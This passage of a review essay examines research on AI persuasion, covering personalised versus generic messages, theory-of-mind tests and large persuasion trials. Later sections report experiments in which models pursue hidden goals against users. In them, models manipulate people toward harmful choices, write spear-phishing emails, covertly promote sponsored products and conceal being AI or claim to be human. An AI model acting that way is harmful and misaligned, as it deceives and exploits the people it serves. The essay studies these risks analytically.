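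When the researchers added the mismatched games back in, o3's advantage over human persuaders remained in the shown condition and became clearer in the hidden one. Seeing people's own values had multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 22, but with these games included the figure was about 1.8, which could easily be chance. The evidence that o3 persuades people better than other people do is therefore stronger than the evidence for the jump from 43% to 94%.

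### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of MindGames with a model newer than o3. Other experiments test parts of the same ability.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the same problem in two settings. In one, a character who likes certain fruit chooses between a nearby box and a basket across the room. In the other, a character who likes certain films chooses between one starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. A general causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to choices should give matching predictions, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. This supports the associative reading, although waiting for a film may not be equivalent to crossing a room. The researchers ran the test in November 2024, on a model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

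*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how two small open models answer questions like the one about Sally. It identifies components that detect when a representation no longer matches the world, and separate components that then retrieve the answer. The detecting components respond to outdated beliefs, photographs and copies of lists in computer code. Adding the internal signal from stories about photographs to stories about beliefs changed the model's answers about as strongly as adding the signal from belief stories did. So these models don't rely only on memorised stories about Sally, and the method they use isn't specific to minds.

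Newer models can plan around a target's beliefs when they are given the starting position. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), six models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. To make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, for example, a model could let them see it there, send them out and then move the clock. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to beat a group of 40 people. Its success depended more on the story's setting, such as a hotel or a wedding, than people's did. The characters obeyed every instruction and had nothing to hide, so the task resembles the shown condition of MindGames and doesn't test whether a model can work out what to ask.

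*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out what their partners didn't know and use this to cooperate. Several copies of a model had to complete household tasks together, each with private information and a limited number of messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45% of direct questions about their partners' knowledge. In a sample of failures, 93% came from problems such as withholding information a partner needed or sending messages to the wrong partner.

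Those zeros exaggerate the weakness, because the researchers had generated the harder tasks largely from examples that leading models had already failed. On the standard tasks, two Gemini models completed about 40% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so they acted on their partners' knowledge better than they reported it. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Although these tasks test cooperation rather than persuasion, the results and GPT-5's fit the pattern in MindGames, where models were good at using a description of someone's mind but did not reliably notice when they lacked one.

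### What a view of the target's mind is worth

o3's success rate against the rational program rose by 59 percentage points when it could see the target's knowledge and values. The prosecutor gained only ten points from knowing which judge was hearing the case, and most trials that gave a persuader demographic data found little benefit.

The design of MindGames helps to explain the large gain. MindGames varied the target's values and knowledge from game to game, so no generic message could suit most targets. In the charity example, each passer-by would care about a different cause and have heard different things about the hospital. The information also covered exactly the beliefs and goals that determined the choice, and the program responded to nothing else.

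It is uncertain whether knowing what human targets value helps o3 persuade them. In the role-play experiment, o3 won 66% of games when it was shown this information and 51% when the information was hidden, a difference that chance could explain. Because o3 could already persuade about half of these people without the information, having it left less room to improve the win rate.

A persuader must also be able to use information about the target, which one of ToMAP's persuaders could not do before training. People playing against the rational program did no better when they could see the target's mind, and the older models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 won at most 20% of the games in which they were shown it.

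## Randomised trials of personalised against generic messages

To measure what personal data adds, researchers have to send both groups a persuasive message and vary only how well it fits the recipient. The comparison message can be generic or tailored to somebody else. A hospital appeal written for the parent of a deaf child, for example, may persuade a reader without children less than a generic appeal would, so a personalised message can more easily outperform it. Some of the reported gains come from comparisons with mismatched messages like this.

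In MindGames, no single message suited most targets. Political messages may be different, as Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that they affect people in broadly similar ways regardless of demographic traits. If so, tailoring a political message to a target's profile would add little to its effect.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz and colleagues (2017) tested personality matching in Facebook advertisements. They used likes to find audiences who were probably extraverted or introverted, or high or low in openness, and showed each audience advertisements written for its own personality type or the opposite one. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the field experiment involved over 3.5 million people. Matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic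 ones.

The rates behind these percentages were very low. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If half of the women saw a matched advertisement and matching raised the purchase rate by 50%, then matching produced about one extra purchase for every 20,000 women who saw a matched advertisement.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its delivery system learns who tends to respond to each advertisement and shows it to more people like them. Suppose the system shows a lively advertisement mostly to younger extraverts and a quiet one mostly to older extraverts. If younger extraverts buy more make-up anyway, the lively advertisement will seem to suit extraverts better even if the wording makes no difference.

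Matz and colleagues replied that the delivery system was very unlikely to explain their results. The pattern of the results supports them, because a system that found better customers for the lively advertisement would make it look better with both extraverts and introverts. To imitate the effect of matching, the system would have to find better customers for the lively advertisement among extraverts and for the quiet one among introverts. This is less likely, but a system that learns separately for each audience could do it.

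Tappin and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by randomly assigning political advertisements within surveys. Argyle and colleagues describe the method as a combination of message pretesting and machine learning. Tappin and colleagues first showed several advertisements to one group of people and trained a program to predict which advertisement would work best on each kind of person. They then compared the program's choices for new people with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall.

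In the first of two studies, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the simpler strategies. Targeting on one fact about each person was enough to produce this gain, and using more facts added no detectable benefit. Most of the advantage came from one of the two policy issues. This fits the example of the two judges, because a profile helps only where it changes which message is best. A campaign that knows one relevant fact about each voter may therefore gain little from learning more.

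### Messages written from a profile

A language model can write a new message for each reader, so a campaign no longer needs a stock of tested advertisements. But the model then has to predict what will work on that reader without measured reactions like those Tappin and colleagues' program learned from.

Several teams found that personalised messages are more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match readers' psychological profiles. These messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), this held even when readers knew that an AI had written the messages, but the size of the gain varied with the subject and the trait, and was larger for openness and extraversion.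 *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent advantage for personality-matched political advertisements over four studies. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports later experiments in which this advantage persisted despite a pop-up warning that an advertisement fitted the reader's personality suspiciously well.

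Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations as well as ratings. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and showed each person six short posts from cancer charities. Two posts were generic, two fitted the person's group and two fitted a very different group. People could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first trial, with 658 people, posts that fitted the wrong group did worse. In the second, with 642, posts that fitted the reader's group did better. Because everyone saw all six posts side by side and had one small sum to divide, a slight preference could move money from one charity to another without anyone giving more.

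The best-known result in favour of personal data comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated a topic online with a person or with GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without them. *Personalized to Persuade* notes that this worked for weakly and moderately held opinions but not for strong ones.

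This comparison can't show how much the personal data contributed, because GPT-4 differs from a human debater in many other ways. GPT-4 without the data did not reliably beat people. But a significant result with the data and a non-significant one without it do not show that the two versions differ, a problem the tuition-fee experiment also had.

### Where a generic message did as well

Hackenburg and Margetts compared personalised and generic messages in a trial with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each reader a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. For some readers, it received up to nine of ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. For others, it received false attributes or none. The generic messages, written without attributes, moved opinion by 6.20 points on average, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the falsely targeted ones by 3.12.

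The difference between correctly targeted and generic messages could be due to chance (p = 0.226). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points for the gain from targeting, which rules out a large average gain but not one of half a point. Knowing nine attributes instead of one made no detectable difference.

On support for NATO, generic messages moved opinion by 8.37 points, correctly targeted messages by 5.62 and falsely targeted ones by only 0.96. GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive without personal data about its readers. Without the generic group, the results would have suggested that accurate personal data made GPT-4 almost six times as persuasive.

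Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that accurate data could make a message worse because GPT-4 may misjudge what a demographic group believes, or may reduce the group to its most common opinion and write something stereotyped and off-putting. The best arguments on these issues may also depend little on who is reading.

Argyle and colleagues compared generic and microtargeted messages in two trials, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 received each person's demographic details and political views before it wrote a microtargeted message. The researchers then had a language model summarise every message's main argument in one sentence. The wording of generic and microtargeted messages differed, but the summaries overlapped heavily. The researchers wanted this overlap because it kept the quality of the arguments equal between groups, but it also means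 that GPT-4 mostly told people the same thing in different words.

Both teams measured opinions straight after the message, so their trials don't show whether tailoring makes a change of mind last longer.

### Personal data compared with training and prompting

The largest trial, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Its average gain of 0.43 points covers three ways in which the researchers used personal data:

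- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included these explanations and nine further facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to a reward model, a second program that chose between possible replies.

The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The reward model could have learned from people's reactions which replies suit which people, but no method in any of the studies gained more than one point from personal data.

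Other changes did more, as the table shows.

| Change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

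Persuasion-specific training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. A small open model that fits on a laptop, when used with the reward model, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model can be seen as a target model of the average participant. Learning what works on people in general increased persuasiveness several times as much as learning about the person in the conversation.

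Two of the prompts, which told the model to pay closer attention to the target, persuaded people less than the basic prompt did. One had the model draw out the person's views at length before arguing, a method called deep canvassing, and the other had it connect the issue to the person's moral values. Both may have done worse because they used up turns that the model would otherwise have filled with evidence. Across all the prompts, those that produced the most checkable claims also tended to be the most persuasive.

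The gains came with a loss of accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to give facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinion by 15.9 points, but 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling one model to make things up slightly raised its share of false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Models may make more false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce many quickly.

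A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. This range applies to conversations in general, not to the extra half-point from personal data, which would be very hard to detect after shrinking by more than half.

Prompting a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same prompt in two trials with 19,145 people in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who supported its position by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by 12.7 with the prompt about facts. The prompt helped Claude and Grok models. The gain of 2.29 points is therefore an average over models from early 2025 and may not hold for a particular model, and the same is true of the 0.43 points for personal data.

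### Answering a believer's own reasons

Someone who thinks the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 may argue that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A general rebuttal might be about the hijackers instead. A person who has heard this reason can answer that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts.

In a 2024 trial, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether personalised dialogues with a language model could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Caffier and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in conviction of about 20% among 2,190 believers, which lasted two months. A fall of that size would take a belief rating of 80 out of 100 down to 64. The comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated, so the trial shows that the dialogues work but not that they work better than a generic rebuttal.

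In the team's later experiments, the effect depended heavily on facts but persisted when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. That message still answered the believer's own reasons, so the experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare tailored messages with the best available rebuttal of the theory written without knowledge of the believer's reasons. The difference could be small for a popular theory, since most believers may give the same few reasons and a good general rebuttal would cover them, but large for someone with an unusual reason.

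Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models hold similar dialogues about candidates with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters about 10 points. The models received each voter's stated political preferences and used them in their replies.

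*Personalized to Persuade* reports that personalisation looked like the most effective strategy when Lin and colleagues analysed the conversations afterwards. They then ran a fourth experiment in which some voters got answers without personalisation, and found no significant difference. The first analysis may have been misleading because the researchers did not control how much each conversation was personalised. Voters who talk freely give the model more information to use and may also be more open to changing their minds, so personalised conversations could do better even if personalisation had no effect.

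### Language models against expert persuaders

Human experts can also judge what a target is like and adapt to them, so comparing how well experts and language models persuade people is an indirect test of how much that skill helps. Among earlier work, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant overall difference between language models and people. It also notes that most studies of language models have used generic messages.

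Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much better human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 87 members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

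Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a non-political conversation did. The canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, the tournament winners by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the language models by about 13. No human persuader in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the models' average.

The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the models still beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points.

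The limit reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with how much they felt the other side had made things up.

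But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. The slowed-down models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. So the debaters persuaded people more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or because people found them easier to talk to. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more.

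Human persuaders did not gain an advantage from attention to the individual either. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening, rather than facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since the persuaders chose their own approach and may have misremembered it, but it agrees with the poor results of deep canvassing in the *Science* trial.

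In a fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. The model's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, which is a generic appeal rather than one tailored to each person.

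Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, among people who answered again, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Participants in these studies were paid to hold a long conversation. Outside such conditions the effects may be much smaller, as in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026).

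### Trials with richer data

Age and party are poor substitutes for what a person believes and wants, so some researchers in 2026 used other kinds of data. Rahman and colleagues tailored arguments about stocks to people's circumstances and values. The share of people who reconsidered their ranking was 24.2 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. With 120 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 36 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

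The design makes this result more impressive than most. The AI knew everyone's initial ranking and reasons, even those of people who got no tailoring, and used the same evidence about the companies with all of them. It argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, so it could not succeed by having the better case. The gain therefore came from connecting the same facts to what the person cared about. The decision was also unusual because a person's circumstances affect which stock suits them, but may have less to do with whether a sanction on China is a good idea.

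*Personalized to Persuade* tested a shallower kind of personalisation and found the opposite result. 407 people decided whether a fictional city should set aside money for risks in a flood-barrier project, as experts recommended. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. For some people, it explained the arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and told them so. The plain version, with a neutral tone and no analogies, reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Adding only analogies or only a warm tone made GPT-5.4 less persuasive, but with both it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

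Explaining flood barriers to a nurse in terms of hospital wards changes how the argument sounds but gives the nurse no further reason to care about the budget. Rahman and colleagues' AI connected its arguments to people's goals. This difference may explain why the two trials disagree, though they also differed in subject, outcome and model.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used data that people cannot easily control. Twenty-four participants wore virtual-reality headsets and argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Before participants knew the model was receiving this data, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12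 of 46 without.

These differences are large, but the measurements may not have caused them. When the model had the measurements, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In the other conversations it had neither. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have made it more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. Wei and colleagues could separate the effects of the measurements and the instructions by giving the model the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate, much as Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false attributes.

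A persuader could also build up data over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had neither. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information, which could affect how much information a later persuader could use. But the models weren't used to persuade people of a chosen view, so the trial can't show whether access to past conversations makes persuasion easier.

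### Why the trials disagree

Chance explains part of the conflict. Suppose opinion ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for where each person started. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. With 250 in each group, they would usually miss any gain below about 3.5 points. If the true gain is small, a trial of that size will detect it only when chance makes the measured gain larger than the true one. Journals and readers also tend to notice positive results more than null ones. So small trials that find clear gains are compatible with a large trial that finds a gain of half a point.

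A lack of data about each person explains less of the small gain from personalisation than one might expect. GPT-4 did no better with nine attributes than with one, and adding people's own explanations of their views did not raise the gain above one point in the *Science* trial. However, a model in a conversation can learn a person's reasons from their first reply, so having them in advance saves at most one turn. The trial therefore measures only the benefit of knowing those reasons early, which is much smaller than the benefit of knowing them at all.

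There is better evidence that models made weak use of the data. Argyle and colleagues' microtargeted messages contained nearly the same arguments as their generic ones. Rahman and colleagues directly compared fitting a message's style to the person with fitting its argument, and only fitting the argument reliably changed people's rankings. Newer models may be better at fitting arguments to people without special instructions. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which did much of the persuading in the large trials, are now several generations old, so rerunning those trials with current models could produce different results.

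Trials on only a few topics can understate or overstate the effect of personalisation. Nearly everyone in Hackenburg and Margetts's trial already supported renewable energy, so no message moved opinion on it much. Most of the gain that Tappin and colleagues found came from one of two issues. The *Science* trial covered 707 issues, so no single issue had much effect on its average, but an average of 0.43 points could still include some issues where personal data makes messages much more persuasive and others where it makes them less so.

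The strength of the generic message probably matters most in these trials. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites earlier work in which microtargeted messages seldom beat the single most persuasive message for the whole population. Language models have made that single message very good. They have also removed the time pressure that made the hospital volunteer guess.

Suppose a charity has ten facts it could mention, and each passer-by will give only after hearing one particular fact, which differs from person to person. A volunteer with time for one fact succeeds 10% of the time by guessing and every time if they know which fact the person needs to hear, so this knowledge raises the success rate by 90 percentage points. A volunteer with time for all ten facts succeeds every time without knowing anything about the person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer this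 as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, since a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a given person is open to.

The example assumes that the other nine facts do no harm. In MindGames, some of the extra facts led the target to choose the wrong proposal, so information about the target's mind helped a great deal. If this account is right, personal data should help most when a message has to be short or when the wrong fact would put the target off. The trials loosely fit this account. Caffier and colleagues found a gain with posts of at most 280 characters, and Hackenburg and Margetts found none with 200-word messages, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to show whether the account is right. A direct test would randomise both message length and the use of personal data.

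## Experiments in which the message works against the target

Most persuasion trials can't show whether the people who changed their minds were worse off for it. Someone persuaded to support a new tax, for example, may well be right. In a smaller group of experiments, the persuader has an aim that is bad for the target, or one the target would object to if they knew about it. The success rate then measures harm as well as persuasion, which limits what researchers can do, since they can't trick people into giving up their savings for a study.

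These experiments use hypothetical decisions, invented products and bonuses of a few dollars. Some don't try to persuade anyone. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) is about fraudulent emails that an attacker writes using facts about the recipient. The researchers showed people emails written by a language model, or emails from real attacks, and asked how suspicious they seemed. The researchers thought that sending the emails to their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns, so the study doesn't show whether the emails would have worked, since people may not click on an email even if it looks innocent.

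### An assistant with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make decisions with the help of GPT-4o. Each person worked through three situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each situation had one sensible option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the buyer's budget, and a cheap one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed that budget. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting, and blaming oneself.

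People rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help the user. The researchers gave a manipulative version a secret goal by awarding it 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 points for either of the others and none for the sensible one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

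In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 41.5% with the manipulative one that had the strategies, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial situations, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative version. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant in the financial situations, 28.3% and 35.8%, both far below the manipulative versions' rate.

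The list of strategies therefore did not detectably increase the harm, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29% of people who used the version with the strategies brought up signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the plain manipulative version. Nobody had asked them about ulterior motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

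All three assistants had the participant's scores on a short personality test, so access to the scores can't by itself explain why the two manipulative ones did more harm. Those two had both a hidden goal and instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires and weaknesses before replying. The experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the reasoning. That would require another assistant with the same goal but no information about the participant.

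The scores may not have mattered much. They described the participant, but the budget and needs under discussion belonged to an imaginary user whose request the researchers had written. The assistant could adapt its manner to the participant, but the facts of the case were the same for everyone. In Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment, adapting an AI's manner to personality did not reliably help. The assistant given the strategies did vary them between financial and emotional situations, but a generic script for each topic could do the same.

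### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured attempts at manipulation separately from changes in what people believed and did, because a model can try to manipulate people and fail. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants talked to a model given a covert goal and told to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model given a covert goal but told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read one-sided information cards.

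A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. If the manipulative replies were spread at random, a five-reply conversation would have an 84% chance of containing at least one with the model instructed to manipulate, and a 37% chance with the model given only a goal.

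However, the first model was seldom more effective. On policy, both models changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the two models did not differ significantly. In finance, the instructions to manipulate made the model better only at strengthening views people already leaned towards. In health, they also made it better at reversing people's preferences.

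One reason the two measures can differ is that a model with a goal can also give ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. A guilt trip then takes the place of a potentially good reason. The techniques may also partly offset each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may resort to fear because someone is already resisting, in which case the appeal to fear didn't cause the failure to persuade.

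Counting the eight techniques can also miss manipulation, because selective disclosure isn't one of them. A model that deceived people using only well-chosen true facts could get a perfect score.

Another weakness is that the outcome measure doesn't show whether anyone was worse off. The model argued for a safe fund with some people and a risky one with others, and neither was plainly the wrong choice. The funds, food supplements and organisations seeking donations were all invented. Akbulut and colleagues treat changed beliefs and small financial commitments as a stand-in for harm, because causing real harm would be indefensible.

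Gemini had no profile of anyone, so stored personal data can't explain its success. It could respond to what people typed, but its advantage over the generic cards may also have come from saying more. In health, the cards did better on one measure. People who read them were more likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who talked to Gemini when it had been given only a goal. The researchers suggest that safety training made Gemini less engaging on health, and that the cards were unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

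### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these experiments to a real attack. The researchers randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly university students and staff, to four groups, emailed them and recorded who clicked a link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
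| --- | --- |
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| One email that human experts wrote for their whole group | 54% |
| Individual emails that a program wrote from automated profiles | 54% |
| The same program with human help | 56% |

The program's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants and inaccurate for 4%. Participants had given their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made it easier to find the right person. The 88% figure may therefore be lower when an attacker knows less about the target.

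The individual profiles seem to add 42 percentage points when compared with the ordinary phishing email, but nothing when compared with the experts' email. The experts knew roughly what kind of people were in their group and wrote one message to suit them all, much as the hospital volunteer might write a single appeal for everyone near a university.

With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between the two could be as much as 28 points in either direction. The two groups' emails also had different writers, so isolating the effect of the profiles would require the same program to write both the individual emails and a single email for everybody.

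Heiding and colleagues expect that sending everyone the same email would work less well in a larger, more varied group, where individual profiles would help more. The program's main advantage may be its low cost. The researchers estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, which could make personalised fraud more common even if each email worked no better than an expert's.

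### Shopping with a hidden sponsor

A company can use its own shopping assistant to persuade customers without impersonating anyone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some participants used a search engine and others talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

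| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

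The detection score is the percentage of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Most people noticed no bias and so scored zero. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also less effective, because the chatbots had to promote the books less forcefully.

The labels didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. The figures are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. The researchers tested the labels in a second study a few weeks after the first, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single study.

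The chatbots had no profile of the shopper, and the sponsored books weren't chosen to suit anyone. But the chatbots connected books to what the shopper had said they liked far more often when the books were sponsored. Shoppers chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of this personalisation. Adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them flatly were both better predictors of a sponsored choice, and neither requires any knowledge of the shopper. A fixed script with glowing descriptions of the sponsored books and dull ones of the rest might have achieved much of the effect, but Salvi and colleagues didn't test one.

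*The Illusion of Choice* gives another example of manipulation that doesn't need a model of the target. In an artificial decision task with known right answers, some people used an AI system that drew on corrupted sources and had instructions to slant the evidence. This reduced their accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

It is harder to say how much the book buyers lost. A chatbot's search returned the five books closest to the request, one of them sponsored, so the chatbot was usually steering people between similar books. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, between 61% and 70% of people in each group took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People who care this little about a choice are probably easy to steer. Someone choosing a pension might be harder to steer, but would also have more to lose.

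### Models that conceal being AI

A chatbot can also mislead people about what it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *RealityTest* (2026). AISI says that people who don't know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely and trust advice too much. In the games that Gausen describes, people had an incentive to keep their secrets from an AI partner, so an AI that could pass for a person had an advantage.

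The institute first asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of their answers were direct questions. Direct questions were rarest in deceptive situations such as scams and online dating, where asking might offend a genuine match.

The institute then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Depending on the model, they admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time. GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question affected disclosure even more than the choice of model did. The models disclosed less often in scam-like roles than in customer service, although their instructions didn't mention disclosure. People are also least likely to ask in scam-like situations, where they most need an honest answer.

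Six of the most open text and speech models revealed that they were AI only 3% to 27% of the time when the institute explicitly instructed them not to. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that all eight leading models tested would conceal that they were AI if instructed to. Seven claimed to be human even without an instruction when this helped with their task.

Some of this concealment may come from staying in character. In *Self transparency failures in expert persona LLMs*, models playing human experts revealed that they were AI 23.7% of the time, and 65.8% when their instructions explicitly allowed it. The rate also differed by role, at 60.1% for financial advisers and 24.1% for neurosurgeons. A model that is only keeping to its role may not be deceiving anyone under a definition that requires intention, but a patient who believes it is a human neurosurgeon still has a false belief.

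These tests used no personal data and measured what models said, but not what happened to anyone who believed them. They don't show that concealment makes a message more persuasive. In one earlier set of trials, personalised messages kept their advantage even when readers knew an AI had written them.

### From volunteers to victims

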